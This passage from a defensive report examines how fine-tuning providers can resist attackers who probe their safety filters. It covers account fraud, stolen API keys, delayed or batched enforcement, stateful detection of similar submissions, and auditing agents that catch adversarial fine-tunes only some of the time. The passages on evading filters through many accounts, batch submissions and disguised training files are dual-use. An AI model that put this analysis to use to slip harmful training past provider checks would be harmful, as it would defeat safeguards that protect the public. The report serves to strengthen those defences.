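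These checks stop people who have only a phone and a card. An attacker could get around them by registering a new company or working through an existing one. Registering 72 companies would be expensive and would leave records, but an attacker who needs only one or two accounts may be willing to register that many. The attacker can also be a genuine company, which would pass the checks without faking anything.

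The honest people most likely to fail verification are students, independent researchers and founders who haven't registered a company yet. A provider that wants them as customers has to offer them an easier way to get access, which attackers can also use. Anthropic found that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through educational accounts, security research programs and startup organizations.

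### Fraudulent accounts on Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows how many accounts a well-funded group can get at an AI company. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

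Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. A customer of such a service doesn't have to open any accounts, and the reseller can spread the cost of bans across all its customers.

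Anthropic responded by tightening verification for the educational, research and startup routes. But in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, it alleged that almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had taken part in another campaign between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* puts the total at nearly 29 million exchanges. That averages about 26 per account per day, which wouldn't be unusual for a programmer who uses Claude at work. The similar number of accounts doesn't show that the new checks had no effect, because the operators may have had older accounts or found other routes, and the checks may have made each account more expensive.

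These are Anthropic's allegations, and the three companies accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Anthropic has used the cases to ask for government help, which gives it a reason to emphasize their scale. Its count of the accounts is probably more reliable than its attribution, because it can count accounts on its own system but has to infer who was behind them.

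The Twitter study shows that bans can still make accounts more expensive. Thomas and colleagues helped Twitter disable 95% of the several million fraudulent accounts that the 27 sellers had registered. The sellers didn't noticeably raise their prices or take longer to deliver, but Twitter had already suspended 90% of the accounts that the researchers bought immediately afterwards. Without replacements, a working account would have cost a buyer about ten times the advertised price. The ban on existing accounts mattered less to new buyers than Twitter's ability to recognise the next batch, which depends on linking accounts by how they behave.

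The Claude campaigns don't show that fine-tuning attackers could use accounts as freely as distillers did. A distiller keeps the answers it received before a ban, but a fine-tuned model stays on the provider's machines, so an attacker who is banned after a job passes loses the model. Until a job passes, though, the attacker has no model to lose. A search that uses up 72 accounts would also need less than 1% of the number in the largest proxy network.

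### Stolen accounts and keys

An attacker can also take over someone else's account or steal its API key, the secret code that a customer's software uses to identify itself. The owner has already passed the provider's checks and built up the spending history, so the attacker avoids all the barriers at sign-up.

The account owner also bears the penalty. OpenAI's *Safety checks* warns that an entire organization can lose access after repeated violations. If an attacker submits harmful training files with a stolen key, the strikes count against the victim, who could lose the account and every fine-tuned model in it. The attacker loses only the key. Strikes are therefore almost useless as a deterrent here, because the attacker has to steal another key only after repeated violations.

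The victim normally pays for the jobs too, and can discover the theft from the charges. But Azure doesn't charge for rejected jobs, so an attacker there could have many files rejected without adding any training charges to the bill. Notifying the account's administrators of every rejection would give the owner a better chance of noticing the theft.

On Azure, separate permissions for training and deployment can stop an attacker who has stolen only a model trainer's login from deploying a model. When a provider suspects that someone has stolen a key, it can disable the key and pause new jobs while it contacts the owner, instead of banning the organization. It should check the owner's explanation, because an attacker who owns the account could also claim that someone stole the key.

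Buying an account carries similar risks. After Thomas and colleagues bought Twitter accounts, someone else logged in to 10% of them, and 6% were resold. The researchers had deliberately left the passwords unchanged, so a buyer who changed them might face less risk. But a seller who kept access to a fine-tuning account could see the attacker's files or use the finished model.

### OpenAI's closure of fine-tuning

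The strictest barrier is to stop accepting new customers. OpenAI has done this for self-serve fine-tuning in stages:

| Date | Who can no longer create fine-tuning jobs |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organizations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| 2 July 2026 | Organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | Everyone else |

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

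OpenAI says it is closing self-serve fine-tuning because customers need it less. In an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), the company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions much better and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". A customer who posted part of the email in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* wondered whether the company was trying to save money. The quoted parts of the email don't mention misuse, so the closure is not evidence that attackers were getting past the filters.

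Because of the closure, attackers can no longer replace a banned account by opening a new one. From 2 July, an old account could be used for fine-tuning only if someone had used a fine-tuned model on it since about 3 May. OpenAI announced this rule eight weeks before it took effect, so the owner of an inactive account could have kept it eligible by sending a request to an old fine-tuned model.

OpenAI hasn't said how many accounts still qualify. Attackers have more reason to avoid strikes if they already have a qualifying account, and more reason to steal or buy one if they don't. A ban also does more harm to honest customers, because an organization that OpenAI bans by mistake or after someone steals its account can't start again with a new one.

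An attacker banned by OpenAI doesn't have to return to it. If fine-tuning from Microsoft, Google or Amazon would serve the same purpose, the attacker only needs to get an account there.

A ban also takes away only the access the account had left, and that shrinks as the end date approaches. In May, an eligible account had eight months of fine-tuning left. On 5 January it will have one day, so the threat of a ban will do very little to deter someone who only wants to submit more jobs. OpenAI also plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027, along with all fine-tuned versions of them. An attacker who gets a GPT-4.1 job through on the last possible day will therefore have the model for about eight days. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, gives an earlier shutdown date, 23 October 2026, for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini.

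## Should a provider act at once or wait?

If a provider rejects a fine-tuning job as soon as it detects a violation, it can prevent harm, but the attacker knows which file caused the rejection and can work out which change mattered. With delayed enforcement, the provider waits some time after detecting a violation before acting on it, so that the attacker can't tell what led to the detection. But if the attacker can use the model in the meantime, the delay may do more harm than it prevents.

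*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla) divides an attack on a social network into four phases. In the first, nobody has detected the attack. In the second, Facebook has detected it but is still preparing a response. In the third, the response works and the attacker hasn't noticed. In the fourth, the attacker notices and looks for a way around it. Facebook tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two, so it responds as fast as it can but hides the response. It would rather respond today with a 2% false positive rate, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than respond tomorrow with a 1% rate, when the attack affects 100,000. A fine-tuning provider has more time, because a finished model does no harm until the provider releases it.

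Delay alone doesn't reduce what an attacker learns from a rejection that names the job. The cause becomes harder to identify only if the provider responds to several jobs together, for example by suspending an account after 20 jobs without saying which ones led to the suspension. Apart from its timing, that response gives the attacker at most one bit of information about the 20 jobs combined.

### How much a delay slows a search

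If each verdict takes D days to arrive, an attacker who needs it before writing the next file can complete at most T/D rounds in T days. For example, OpenAI will stop accepting fine-tuning jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027, 91 days after 7 October 2026. In those 91 days, an attacker could complete at most 13 rounds if each verdict takes a week, or more than 2,000 if each takes an hour.

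The limit applies separately to each line of attack, so an attacker with five independent lines gets five verdicts every D days. Some searches also don't have to be sequential. Finding one flagged record among 1,000 takes ten rounds of halving, but the customer can instead choose ten overlapping halves in advance, so that each record would produce a different pattern of passes and failures. The customer can then submit all ten files together and find the record after a single wait. An attacker with 1,000 unrelated ideas doesn't need to wait between jobs either.

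A delay matters more to an attacker who learns from failures. In the earlier example, the 1,000 ideas fell into 20 families, and working through them one at a time took about 35 jobs on average, or about 35 weeks with weekly verdicts. The attacker could finish in two weeks by submitting one idea from each family in the first week and everything else in the right family in the second, but this could take 69 jobs. The attacker would collect more strikes, and the larger batches might be easier for the provider to notice.

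Delays can also weaken strikes. If a rejection counts towards a ban only when the provider announces it, an account could submit hundreds of bad files before its seventh strike. A provider can prevent this by limiting how many jobs an account may have awaiting a verdict. If the limit is c jobs and the attacker has a accounts, the number of verdicts per day is at most

a × c / D

If a provider delays each decision by seven days and limits each account to three undecided jobs at a time, 500 jobs would take an attacker more than three years with one account but only three weeks with 72. The protection therefore depends on the price of a new account.

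### Separating four decisions

A provider can stop the training, release the model, tell the customer and ban the account at different times.

Stopping the training early saves computing power, but a customer who sees the job stop knows that the file failed. The provider could avoid this by showing the job as "in progress" without training anything. It would also have to withhold the training measurements and checkpoints for every job until it accepts or rejects the file.

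The most important decision for preventing harm is when to release the model. Microsoft already tests fine-tuned models on Azure before customers can deploy them, and reports any failure immediately. It could keep the same test but wait a week to report the result. Nobody could use the model during that week, which would remove most of the harm from waiting.

The provider can then choose when to tell the customer, perhaps by announcing all results on a fixed day. If rejected jobs are free, as they are on Azure, it would also have to delay the bill, because a missing charge would reveal the rejection early.

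A provider can wait even longer to ban the account. If it bans several accounts together, the attacker can't easily match each ban to a particular job. But until the ban, the attacker can keep using the provider's other services and any fine-tuned models that have already passed. If the account is stolen, its real owner still needs to be warned right away.

Withholding the model still makes honest customers wait, and the provider still needs to keep enough evidence to explain its decision later. Microsoft says it doesn't store training data in connection with its evaluations and keeps only the final assessment, so a later review would need another copy of the file. Waiting helps catch a harmful model that passes the evaluation only if the provider uses the extra time to examine it more closely.

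### Which jobs should wait?

If only suspicious jobs have to wait, an attacker can treat a wait as a rejection. The provider could also delay some unflagged jobs at random, but it would need many such decoys. Suppose an attacker designs files that the filter flags half the time. If the provider delays every flagged job and 5% of the others, the attacker still gets about 0.86 bits of information from seeing whether a job waits. To cut this to half a bit, the provider would have to delay about 30% of the unflagged jobs.

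A better approach is to base the delay on the account's history. After an account's second rejection, for instance, the provider could delay every later job from that account by a week, whether or not the filter flags the file. The attacker would know that the account was under suspicion but couldn't learn anything about a particular file from the wait. Most honest customers would never face the delay.

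Riot Games, which makes the shooting game Valorant, appears to use delays selectively. According to Siege.gg, one of Riot's three types of ban is a delayed suspension for accounts it has identified as repeat offenders. OpenAI also considers recent account activity when deciding whether a request to one of its models needs extra safety checks, though it tells the user about those checks.

### A worked example

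Waiting is better than acting at once if the harm it postpones is greater than the harm done in the meantime plus the burden on honest customers. Let n be the number of rounds an attacker needs and h the harm a working model does per day. Assume the harm ends on a fixed date, such as the day the provider retires the base model, so every day of delay prevents one day of harm.

If the provider holds each model until its verdict, every round takes D days longer. The delay then prevents harm worth

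n × D × h

If the provider releases each model at once and acts D days later, the attacker can use the final model without waiting for its verdict, so the delay prevents only (n − 1) × D × h of harm. But the attacker can also use the n − 1 flagged models for D days each. If those models are as harmful as the final one, together they do as much harm as the delay prevents, and the provider gains nothing by waiting.

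Suppose the attacker needs ten rounds, the delay is seven days, and a working model does $1,000 of harm a day. The same rule affects 100 honest jobs, and holding one costs the customer $20 a day. Ten of these jobs are false positives. If the provider releases those models and withdraws them a week later, each customer loses $1,000 because they have started to rely on the model.

| Compared with immediate rejection | Release now, act after seven days | Hold the model for seven days |
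|---|---|---|
| Harm postponed | +$63,000 | +$70,000 |
| Harm from flagged models | −$63,000 | $0 |
| Cost to honest customers | −$10,000 | −$14,000 |
| Net result | −$10,000 | +$56,000 |

Releasing the models could still be worthwhile if the flagged ones did much less harm than the final one, perhaps because the attacker had trained them on small test files.

Holding the models is worthwhile only if there are fewer than 500 honest jobs per attacker, since each honest job held costs $140. The earlier example of 100,000 jobs had 999 honest jobs for every attacker job, so holding them all would delay 9,990 honest jobs for every ten from an attacker, at a cost of almost $1.4 million. The result also assumes that the attacker must wait for each verdict before submitting the next job. If they could submit all ten jobs together, the hold would delay the harm by only seven days. That delay is worth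 $7,000, half the $14,000 cost to honest customers.

### What happened when Instagram waited a day

*Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) compared immediate and delayed enforcement on Instagram. It studied services that customers paid to make their accounts more popular. Customers gave the services their passwords, and the services used the accounts to follow people or like photos automatically.

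Instagram set a daily limit based on normal activity and tried two responses to follows above that limit. For a tenth of accounts, it blocked the extra follows immediately. For another tenth, it let them through and removed them a day later. A third group received neither treatment.

During the six-week test, the services reacted to blocking at once by reducing their follows to below the limit, and then kept probing to find it. The speed suggested that their software was checking for blocks, and the researchers found published code for one service that did this. The services didn't react to delayed removal, although it eventually undid the same follows. They still didn't react when Instagram extended delayed removal to 90% of their customers for a week, but they cut back again when it switched to blocking.

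Instagram blocked likes and delayed the removal of follows for several more months. The services moved their likes to other computer networks, where the block didn't apply. Two related services eventually moved their follows back to a network where Instagram was still removing them, which suggests they never noticed the removals.

The delay worked because the services checked whether Instagram accepted a follow, not whether it lasted, and their customers lost out. An attacker who fine-tunes a model is more like the customer, since they want to use the result and will notice if it disappears. The services also thought they had succeeded, whereas someone whose job is on hold knows a decision is pending. The study is therefore better evidence for hiding a response than for merely postponing it.

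### Ban waves in online games

Game companies often ban cheaters in waves. The best-known example is Valve Anti-Cheat, which looks for the signatures of known cheat programs on players' computers. Valve says its bans are permanent but doesn't say how soon after detection it issues them. Valve's *I've been VAC banned* also says the company won't tell players which program caused a ban.

Blix.gg, a gaming site, reports that Valve originally banned cheaters almost immediately but later started waiting about three to four weeks. By then, more players have started using a new cheat, so Valve can ban them all together. In one wave reported by TechSpot, Valve issued more than 28,500 bans on a Wednesday and 61,423 the next day, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 on most days. Valve may have saved up these bans, or it may have just discovered a popular cheat.

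Cheat developers usually update their cheats within a few days of a mass ban, according to *Identify As A Human Does* (2024), a paper on detecting cheats in shooting games. If a company waited three weeks to ban and developers then needed three days to recover, a cheat would work for 21 days out of every 24. Players who used it would still lose their accounts in each ban, so mass bans may discourage buyers more than sellers.

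Even a short delay can give cheat developers time to record an advertisement before the ban arrives, as Riot complains in a quote in Esports.gg's *Riot claims victory in anti-cheat battle*. Someone with a harmful fine-tuned model could likewise save its answers before losing access, so withdrawing the model later wouldn't undo all the harm.

Some companies delay new detection methods rather than individual bans. EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026) explains that the company stores new detections and releases them around the start of a season, when cheating usually increases. EA reports that the share of matches with at least one suspected cheater rose from 2.53% at the start of March to a peak of 3.27% that month, while it was storing detections, and reached 4.95% in April. EA's chart shows that the share fell sharply in mid-May and then rose again.

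This pattern doesn't prove that storing detections caused the increase, because more people may have tried to cheat. The measure also changes as EA learns more. EA revised its figure for 31 December from 3.09% to 2.28% a month later, and attributed part of January's rise to better detection. In the same month, it introduced a method to speed up bans, so it doesn't always treat waiting as the best choice.

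Waiting also makes mistakes harder to understand. echa7s points out in *About the logic issues of anti-cheating* that a player banned days after the event may not be able to work out what caused the ban. A fine-tuning customer with several versions of a dataset would have the same problem if the provider didn't name the rejected file.

A bank has to approve or decline a card payment within seconds, but an online shop can accept the payment and hold the parcel while it checks the order. If the order fails the check, the shop can cancel it before losing anything. A fine-tuning provider can also hold a finished model while it checks the job, but by then it has already paid for the training.

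### OpenAI's warnings and suspensions

OpenAI's published rules for using its models include several delays, but they don't seem meant to hide what triggered the enforcement. If a user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can hold back a streamed answer while it runs more checks. If the answer fails, the user sees none of it. The principle is the same as for holding a fine-tuned model, but here the user learns the result as soon as the checks end.

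OpenAI usually warns an organization seven days before cutting off its access to GPT-5, which gives an honest business time to find the user causing the trouble. The business can attach a separate identifier to each user so OpenAI can block one person instead of everyone. An attacker who controls the organization gets the same warning and learns from it that they have to change something.

OpenAI acts faster for some models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily revoke access while it reviews suspicious activity. If a business uses a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI may revoke only the affected user's access, after a human review and warnings. A customer who needs access back before a seven-day period ends can appeal.

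These rules concern requests to a model, and OpenAI doesn't publish similar deadlines for rejected fine-tuning jobs. They show that a warning can be prompt without being informative. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer complains that neither OpenAI's warning nor its response to an appeal identified the prompt or the rule involved. The developer didn't know what to change, and a later warning wouldn't have helped.

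Before EA began enforcing a stricter security check on players' computers, it showed warnings for several weeks so that legitimate players could update their systems (EA, 2026). A fine-tuning provider could also warn customers before introducing a rule that they can meet only by fixing the actual problem. Announcing a new way of recognising disguised files would be riskier.

### Returning an unchanged model

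A provider could also accept a bad file, pretend to train on it, and return the original model. This silent measure prevents the harm without revealing to the customer that the provider has acted. Facebook did something similar with suspected phishing accounts by hiding their messages from the intended victims but not from the senders.

The trick is harder with fine-tuning because the attacker can test the model. Someone trying to remove its refusals needs only a few requests to find out whether it still refuses. Even an honest customer would probably notice, since OpenAI recommends keeping some examples out of the training file and using them to compare the new model with the original.

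A provider that rejects a job but returns an unchanged model could mislead an attacker for a while, because training sometimes has little effect. The attacker might blame the number of examples or the training settings and waste several attempts. But an attacker who also trained on harmless data could see whether fine-tuning worked normally for that account. Once they knew the provider used this trick, they could treat an unchanged model as a rejection.

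OpenAI has switched models for ordinary requests, though not to fool people probing its fine-tuning filter. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities* reports that users noticed ChatGPT sending some GPT-4o conversations to another model, and that OpenAI confirmed it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes adding a message to Codex, its coding tool, to tell users when their requests had been rerouted. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that these requests went to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. Telling users about the switch gives attackers some information, but it also lets honest users report a mistake or stop relying on the weaker model.

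The strongest objection to secretly returning an unchanged model is that the provider would deceive honest customers too. In the earlier example of 100,000 jobs, honest customers would receive about 91% of the unchanged models. They might spend days looking for a fault in their data or put the unchanged model into their product. They also couldn't appeal, as they could after an open rejection, because they wouldn't know the provider had refused the job. The provider would even have to charge them for training that never happened, since waiving the fee would reveal the deception.

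## Can a provider recognise a series of attempts as one attack?

A provider can slow an attacker down by changing when it announces its verdicts, but it may still be judging each job on its own. After its attacks on prompt filters, the UK AI Security Institute called for batch-level monitoring, in which a provider judges many submissions together. The provider might then notice that 20 rejected jobs were all versions of one file.

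### Why probing leaves a pattern

An attacker who wants to learn from a rejection has to keep most of the file the same in the next attempt, because if they change everything, they learn little about why the last file failed. They therefore tend to submit a series of files in which each differs slightly from the last and most are rejected.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about attacks on classifiers in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. Attackers first have to study their target, which looks very different from ordinary use. Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected this stage because they usually test a model in isolation, where the attacker can query it freely. A company that runs a model as part of a larger system can monitor who uses it and how.

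A fine-tuning provider could look for probing by reducing each record in a new file to a short fingerprint and searching for earlier files that share many of the same fingerprints. It would ignore records from popular public datasets, since many unrelated customers use those. It could then group the matching files and count the rejections, the near-duplicate files that followed each one, and the accounts involved. If the counts were unusual, a person would review the whole group.

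A provider has to look for related attempts across all accounts, because an attacker with 72 accounts may submit only seven files from each. Shared payment cards, phone numbers and ID documents can link accounts. Matching files can also link them, since two strangers are unlikely to upload the same unpublished records. A match might also reveal a stolen account, if its latest file resembles files from a banned account and is unlike anything its owner has trained on before.

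Similar files are good evidence that jobs belong together but weak evidence of an attack, because honest customers submit them too. For example, some customers on the forum tested one record per file or ran the same data twice. Companies may also retrain every month on the old file plus some new examples, or try several settings on the same data. Comparing files can also miss an attacker who has 1,000 unrelated ideas, because the files may have little text in common.

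### Tests on image classifiers

The main experiments on recognising a series of queries used image classifiers. The attacker wants the classifier to mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. To find such a change, they send the classifier thousands of slightly different versions of the picture and use its answers to choose the next ones.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector that stores each account's recent images. It compares every new image with the 50 most similar earlier ones and flags it if the average difference is too small. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary images sent in random order. The provider closes an account when the detector flags one of its images, so the attacker loses one account per detection.

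Two existing attacks still succeeded every time, but one set off the detector 288 times on average and the other 6,377 times. Both were detected about once every 51 images, the fastest possible rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier images. Chen and colleagues then designed attacks to avoid detection, and the most effective of these still set it off 97 times. This is not a strong deterrent, because 97 accounts cost about $25 at 26 cents each, the average price of a US phone verification.

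*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) avoids this weakness by comparing images across all accounts and rejecting every match instead of relying on bans. It cuts each image into short overlapping segments and converts each segment into a hash, a number that can't practically be turned back into the segment. It keeps 50 hashes as the image's fingerprint and flags a new image if more than 25 of its hashes match those of an earlier image.

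Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image datasets. It detected every attack and flagged fewer than 0.1% of benign images. Detection usually took two to seven images, although detecting one slow attack took 19 to 48. When Blacklight rejected the images it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found that attackers can defeat stateful defences by adapting to them. The defender can respond by counting less similar images as matches, but this flags more images from honest users.

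Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, showed mathematically why a defender can't escape this trade-off. In their simplest model, let f be the false positive rate and m the chance that an attacker's change is large enough to avoid a match. The detector misses the attacker at least when the original image has its usual fingerprint, which has probability 1 − f, and the change is large enough. Therefore

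detection rate ≤ 1 − m(1 − f)

If half the attacker's changes are large enough and the false positive rate is 1%, the detector catches at most 50.5% of the altered images. Hooda and colleagues also tested two existing detectors, including Blacklight, on up to a million images. Catching more attack images always meant flagging more legitimate ones, and the trade-off got worse as the attacker's changes got larger. But larger changes make the answers less useful to the attacker. When Li and colleagues added random noise to the attack images, the strongest noise they tried stopped every attack.

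The low false positive rates came from collections of mostly unrelated pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) added stills from surveillance cameras, which look very similar but aren't part of an attack. It also proposed a second check for groups of at least 15 similar images, based on the classifier's confidence scores. The scores tend to drift during an attack because each image depends on the classifier's earlier outputs, whereas a camera's pictures don't.

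| Method | Attack images caught (small / larger images) | False positive rate (small / larger images) |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 97% / 91% | 31% / 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% / 54% | 0% / 0% |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 100% / 100% | 0% / 6% |

Lee and colleagues define the false positive rate in two ways. The figures are probably the share of honest images that each method flagged, because 29% of the honest images were camera stills and Blacklight's false positives were mostly stills.

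### From images to training files

None of these studies tested training files. The fingerprints should work well on them, because people already used similar methods to find plagiarised code and spam before Li and colleagues adapted them to images. However, a fingerprint based on exact text can miss a reworded record.

The false positive rates are less likely to transfer to fine-tuning. A legitimate customer who keeps revising a dataset submits many similar versions, much as a surveillance camera records many similar images, so a provider that relied on similarity alone should expect a false positive rate far above 0.1%.

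Lee and colleagues' second check may not help much either. A provider could watch for a fall in its filter's private score from one version of a file to the next, which would happen if an attacker were improving a disguise. But an honest customer, unlike a camera, also responds to the filter's answers, and removing the flagged records lowers the score too.

A provider may learn more from what changed between submissions. Honest customers often delete the records they think caused the rejection, while an attacker has to keep enough harmful material for the model to learn from. A reviewer who compares five versions of the dataset is more likely to notice this than one who sees only the last. But an honest customer might also reword a record instead of deleting it, for example if the filter misread a medical text.

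A fine-tuning attack may also involve too few jobs for some of these methods to detect it. An attacker who needs only 20 jobs would finish before Chen and colleagues' detector had the 50 earlier submissions it requires. Blacklight can find a match on the second submission, so it suits fine-tuning better.

Any response to a detected series also gives the attacker information. Chen and colleagues estimate that closing an account as soon as the detector flags it could reveal about 5.6 bits of information about the detector, because the attacker sees which query triggered the ban. If the provider instead waits until the account's query count reaches the next power of two, a ban reveals at most about 4.4 bits for accounts with up to a million queries.

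### Why a second rejection proves little

In the earlier example of 100,000 jobs, most rejected jobs came from honest customers because attackers were rare. If the same filter checks one job from each of 10,000 customers, ten of whom are attackers, it rejects jobs from about 100 honest customers and nine or ten attackers.

A second rejection does not establish that a customer is an attacker, because honest customers who try again are resubmitting versions of files that the filter has already misread. Suppose all 100 rejected honest customers and all the rejected attackers edit their files and try again, and the filter still catches 95% of attackers' jobs. If half of the honest customers' repairs fail, 50 of them receive a second rejection, compared with nine attackers. Only one honest customer would be rejected twice if honest resubmissions again had just a 1% chance of rejection.

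| Rejections in a row | Attackers | Honest customers | Attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 2 | 9.0 | 50 | 15% |
| 3 | 8.6 | 25 | 26% |
| 5 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 55% |
| 7 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 82% |

A second rejection therefore adds little evidence of an attack, while a seventh looks like strong evidence. But the table assumes that half of all honest repairs succeed in every round, whereas some honest customers have data that the filter will misread every time. If ten of the 100 honest customers have such data and keep trying, about 11 will reach seven rejections, compared with seven attackers, so an automatic ban at that point would affect more honest customers than attackers.

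Counting rejections also works only if attackers stay on one account. If they switch accounts after every second rejection, no account reaches seven, and the provider has to link the accounts to see the series. A long run of rejections is a good reason to examine the files more closely, but not to ban the account before doing so.

### Auditing agents

An AI agent could do part of that review. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an agent the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned model. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4 in the main tests, reads examples from the file and works out what they might teach. It then sends the same requests to both models and compares the answers. Depending on the test, it can also summarize the whole file, run code, and adapt a set of 330 harmful requests to the training data.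 Finally, it gives a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider decides which scores are too high.

The agent needs both the file and the models. The file may reveal a hidden trigger that a standard safety test would miss, but checking the text alone isn't enough, since OpenAI's public moderation model flagged nothing in most of the attack files.

Egler and colleagues tested eight attacks from earlier research and five harmless fine-tuned models, and audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table gives the share of attack audits that exceeded the threshold at three false positive rates.

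| What the agent could do | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the file and query both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus adapted harmful requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Read and query, with ten audits and a lead auditor | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

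The best detection rate at 1% false positives, 56.2%, is less reliable than it looks. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so 1% is a single false positive, and raising the threshold enough to remove it cuts detection to 6.2%. Five harmless models also can't represent the variety of data that customers upload. The last row may be more useful to a provider, because combining ten audits caught almost half of the attacks with no false positives.

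An audit that only reads the file and queries the models takes several minutes and costs about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning jobs in the study. But it detects 20.3% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, and more thorough audits cost more. Auditing all 10,000 jobs in the earlier example this way would cost about $10,000, catch two of the ten attackers, and flag about 100 honest customers.

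The agent caught every type of attack at least once with the full set of tools. It did worst on training data made up of number sequences from a misbehaving model, because nothing in the numbers looked harmful. It also sometimes gave harmless models high risk scores. For example, it treated a dataset about proteins and disease as false medical information. It flagged a model trained on Kashmiri text because the model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though the answers it gave weren't very useful. Some of these false positives identified real weaknesses that honest customers had caused by accident.

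Audits of the same model can produce different scores, which helps an attacker who resubmits a file. If each audit independently had a 56.2% chance of catching a harmful job, an attacker who submitted the same file three times would get it through at least once 82% of the time. If the provider instead applied any high score to all similar files, it would catch that attacker 92% of the time. Honest customers with three similar jobs would face about a 3% risk of a false positive instead of 1%.

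A provider could also run the expensive audits only on customers with two rejections. In the base-rate example, that means 59 audits instead of 10,000. With the full set of tools, the agent would flag about five of the nine attackers and fewer than one of the 50 honest customers, if its errors were unrelated to the filter's. They may well be related, since the agent and a filter that misclassifies medical text could both be wrong about the same protein dataset.

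### What a privacy promise costs the defender

To recognise a series of attempts, a provider needs records of the earlier ones, but Azure keeps only the verdict from its safety evaluations. Microsoft also runs these evaluations in a separate private workspace for each customer, in the same geographical area as the customer's Azure resource. A hospital or law firm that trains a model on confidential records has good reason to want these protections.

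But if Azure keeps only the verdict, it can count an account's rejections but can't compare the files. It can't tell whether a customer removed the harmful records or disguised them, or whether two accounts submitted the same data. It also can't recheck old files after discovering a new type of attack. The promise covers only the evaluations, so Azure may still hold the uploaded file elsewhere on the customer's behalf. Customers might object if Azure used that copy to look for attackers, since that would be a different purpose.

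Fingerprints are a possible compromise. Blacklight's fingerprints take up about 2 GB per million images. At the same size per record, a provider could store fingerprints for 10,000 jobs of 1,000 records each in about 20 GB, so storage costs are hardly an obstacle. But someone with access to the system could still check whether a customer's file contained a particular known text. It is also unclear whether Microsoft's promise would allow fingerprints, since they are derived from the training data but aren't the data itself.

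The provider also has to decide how long to keep fingerprints. Li and colleagues suggest deleting Blacklight's about once a day. An attacker who stopped after each rejection and waited for the next deletion would need about three years to complete the fastest attack they tested. In fine-tuning, the attacker whose 1,000 ideas fell into 20 families needs only about 35 jobs, and could finish in about five weeks by submitting one a day. A fine-tuning provider would therefore need to keep fingerprints for months.

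The provider could limit the intrusion on customers by keeping fingerprints only for rejected files. In the base-rate example, that would affect about 110 of the 10,000 customers. The provider could still recognise a series of rejections, but it would miss similarities to files that had passed.

### Learning from rejected jobs

A rejection with no explanation gives the attacker at most one bit of information, while the provider receives the whole file. If the provider can use that file to improve the filter, each failed attempt may make the next one harder.

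*Rapid Response* (2024) tested this idea on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers retrained a filter on a few observed jailbreaks and variations generated from them. The retrained filter blocked far more jailbreaks, including types it hadn't seen, though it also refused modestly more harmless requests. A training file is longer than a prompt and its effect is harder to predict, so the same method may work less well for fine-tuning. But even a small update could make some of the verdicts the attacker had already received out of date.

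The provider can't retrain its filter to treat every rejected file as an attack. Of the roughly 110 rejected files in the base-rate example, 100 came from honest users, and the filter would learn to keep rejecting files like theirs. An attacker could also submit files designed to mislead the retraining. Someone has to review the files first, though a reviewer who checks a cluster could label many files at once.

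A provider could learn the most from the harmful file that passed its checks, but it won't know the file was harmful until someone notices the model being misused. By then, the provider may no longer have the file.

Even a small increase in false positives can outweigh the benefit of retraining when attackers are rare. If retraining raised the false positive rate from 1% to 1.5%, the filter would reject another 50 honest jobs in the example, which has only ten attackers. A provider can estimate this increase before switching filters by running the new one on jobs it previously accepted, if the customers have agreed to let it keep their files.

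## When does an attacker not need repeated attempts?

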